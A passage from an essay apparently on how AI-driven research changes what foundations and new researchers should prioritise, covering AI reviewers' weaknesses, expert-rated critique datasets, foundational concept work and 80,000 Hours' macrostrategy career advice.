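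so *s* has to stay below 37.5 percent. If an AI reviewer also rejects half the papers that disagree with it, the limit falls to about 17 percent. Real questions have more than two answers, and a good summary does more than count papers, but a foundation should ask where the reports got their conclusions before it is impressed that they agree.

In Kuhle's model, all this reverses if the effort of checking falls faster than the effort of writing. Google has built an AI agent to look for flaws in papers, and *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) gives as the reason that human checking will not keep pace with AI output. In Achim's model, making research easier to produce is harmless when its quality is visible, but can reduce the amount of verified knowledge when quality is hidden, because weak researchers can then imitate strong ones more easily. Checking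 may well improve faster than writing for spreadsheets and citations. But AI judges still accept too many bad philosophical arguments, so a foundation should expect plausible but wrong reports to be most common in philosophy.

### Work that makes later AI research better

Later AI will redo much of today's research, but some work done now would improve that later research or help people use it better.

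Expert ratings of arguments are a good example, because developers can use them to train and test models. They are also fairly cheap. Cooper and colleagues took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique of a short text. At that pace, one expert would need between one and three months of full-time work to produce the 2,140 ratings in their current dataset. Rating longer texts takes longer, and somebody has to find or write the critiques first, but a small foundation could still pay for a dataset of this size.

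Strong critiques in an AI's style and weak ones in a careful human's style would be more useful additions to the dataset than another thousand like the existing ones. In the 2025 version, the critiques written by models were disproportionately weak, while the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves were almost always strong, so a model could score well by recognising the style. Also, 163 of the 442 positions had only one rated critique, so those positions couldn't test whether a model ranks a good objection above a bad one.

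GiveWell already has a small dataset of this sort, having published AI critiques of its programmes and said which critiques its researchers thought worth investigating. If other charities did the same, and added a sentence explaining each rejection, developers could train models to tell which problems matter, the skill AI reviewers most lack.

People who can judge AI research will also remain valuable until AI can reliably judge its own. GiveWell found that AI often criticised data or methods that GiveWell doesn't use, a mistake that only researchers who knew GiveWell's models would notice. Those researchers also got better results from the AI by asking for evidence and challenging weak arguments. That knowledge takes years to acquire, so a foundation that stops training researchers because it expects AI to replace them soon may have nobody to supervise the AI if it arrives late or is worse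 than expected.

Building support for an idea takes time too, because people have to hear about it, argue over it and come to trust whoever is proposing it. In their just-in-time argument, Vaintrob and her co-authors expect that coalitions formed early may persist for some way into the AI transition. Research has had this kind of influence before. 80,000 Hours reports that Toby Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office after publishing a book on existential risk, and contributed to a major report calling for AI regulation.

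But bad ideas can win lasting support too. 80,000 Hours also describes the effects of Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, which predicted imminent global famine. Many Indian states came to require sterilisation before people could get water, ration cards or medical care, but the famine fears turned out to be wildly overblown. It is therefore safest to build early coalitions around ideas that better research is unlikely to overturn, such as keeping important decisions reversible, rather than around a detailed plan for sharing out galaxies.

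### The dispute over foundational work

Vaintrob and her co-authors also want people to work now on what they call foundational questions. One is whether we should think of an AI system as a tool or as something more like an individual, and how we should think of a system made up of other systems, or of people and AI together. Another is whether takeovers by misaligned AI, coups and catastrophic misuse are the main dangers or just the easiest to describe.

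Their reason is that AI may work well with existing concepts before it can devise better ones. Liang's model similarly predicts that AI will speed up the use of existing knowledge much more than exploration at the frontier.

Whether such work is worthwhile depends partly on how much research AI does before it becomes good at devising concepts. Suppose AI does the equivalent of 10,000 expert hours of research on AI takeovers in that period, and a clearer idea of what a takeover is would make that research 5 percent more useful. The gain would be worth 500 hours, slightly more than the time of a philosopher who found the idea in 400. But if she had only a one in five chance of succeeding, the expected gain would be 100 hours, and she should have done something else. If AI does 100,000 hours of research in that period, the expected gain at the same odds is 1,000 hours and the project is clearly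 worthwhile. If AI learns to devise concepts at the same time as it learns everything else, the gain is close to zero.

Such work is also slow and hard to evaluate, as one sceptical reader pointed out. A funder might wait two years for a new way of classifying AI systems and still not know whether it was any good. Bentham's Bulldog's point about experiments is another reason against starting early, because a capable AI could very quickly do work that requires only thought.

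The same reader saw no obvious way to prioritise slow, non-urgent work that is hard for AI, other than trying to make AI better at it. The philosopher could instead spend 400 hours rating short critiques to train an AI. At ten minutes each, she would rate 2,400, more than Cooper and colleagues' whole dataset contains. She would be much surer of producing something useful, but the AI would learn to judge arguments and might still be poor at inventing concepts.

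The objection is strong against open-ended projects but weaker against concepts that somebody needs for an early decision, such as a legal definition of AI systems that improve themselves. Lawyers and engineers would start using such a definition at once and would soon find cases it handles badly. Researchers could also test a new concept by giving AI agents the same question with and without it, then asking experts to compare the results without knowing which were which. If the concept made no difference after several trials, researchers would have little reason to spend another year on the project.

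### Should people still train for this work?

In April 2026, 80,000 Hours published Zershaaneh Qureshi's career review, *Work on macrostrategy research to help shape humanity's future*. Qureshi recommends the work to people who are well suited to it, especially if they focus on the future of AI. The main drawbacks, according to Qureshi, are that there are few jobs, it is hard to know whether you are making progress, and you may have less direct influence than you would in AI governance or technical safety.

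The full review says that candidates need to notice which questions matter, write well and keep going on hard problems without much guidance. Outside universities, employers often care more about these abilities than about qualifications. 80,000 Hours suggests that people test themselves by spending 10 or 20 hours on a research question. It doubts that working independently or in a university is usually the most effective option, because these researchers may get less useful feedback and have fewer ways to influence decisions.

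The review cites better AI both as a reason for optimism, because it might make progress easier, and as a reason to leave speculative questions until later. 80,000 Hours concludes that some people should still look ahead, since nobody knows which risks will prove urgent, and it advises against relying on early automation. That is sensible advice for the field as a whole, even after November's shorter forecasts, but a newcomer can't learn from it which skills AI will make less valuable.

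80,000 Hours says that a philosophy PhD may be the easiest way into academic macrostrategy, but training for that long is risky. If the median forecast for a hundredfold increase in research capacity is five years away, someone who starts a five-year PhD today has an even chance of finishing after the increase. A fellowship of a few months carries much less of that risk. In career advice from May 2026, 80,000 Hours also says that a new graduate and a senior government official should time their efforts differently because they have very different amounts of leverage. The official can use what she knows about AI policy this year, while the graduate may have little influence until some of the early decisions are over.

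The skills that the review puts first, such as choosing questions and noticing uncertainty, also seem to be among the slowest for AI to acquire. Quantitative analysis and forecasting, which it calls helpful but not always essential, are getting cheaper fast. A newcomer taking the 10-to-20-hour test could learn something about her own prospects by giving the same question to a good AI system and asking an experienced researcher to compare the two answers. If hers is better only because she interviewed three people and the AI interviewed none, that would still help her decide where to spend her time.
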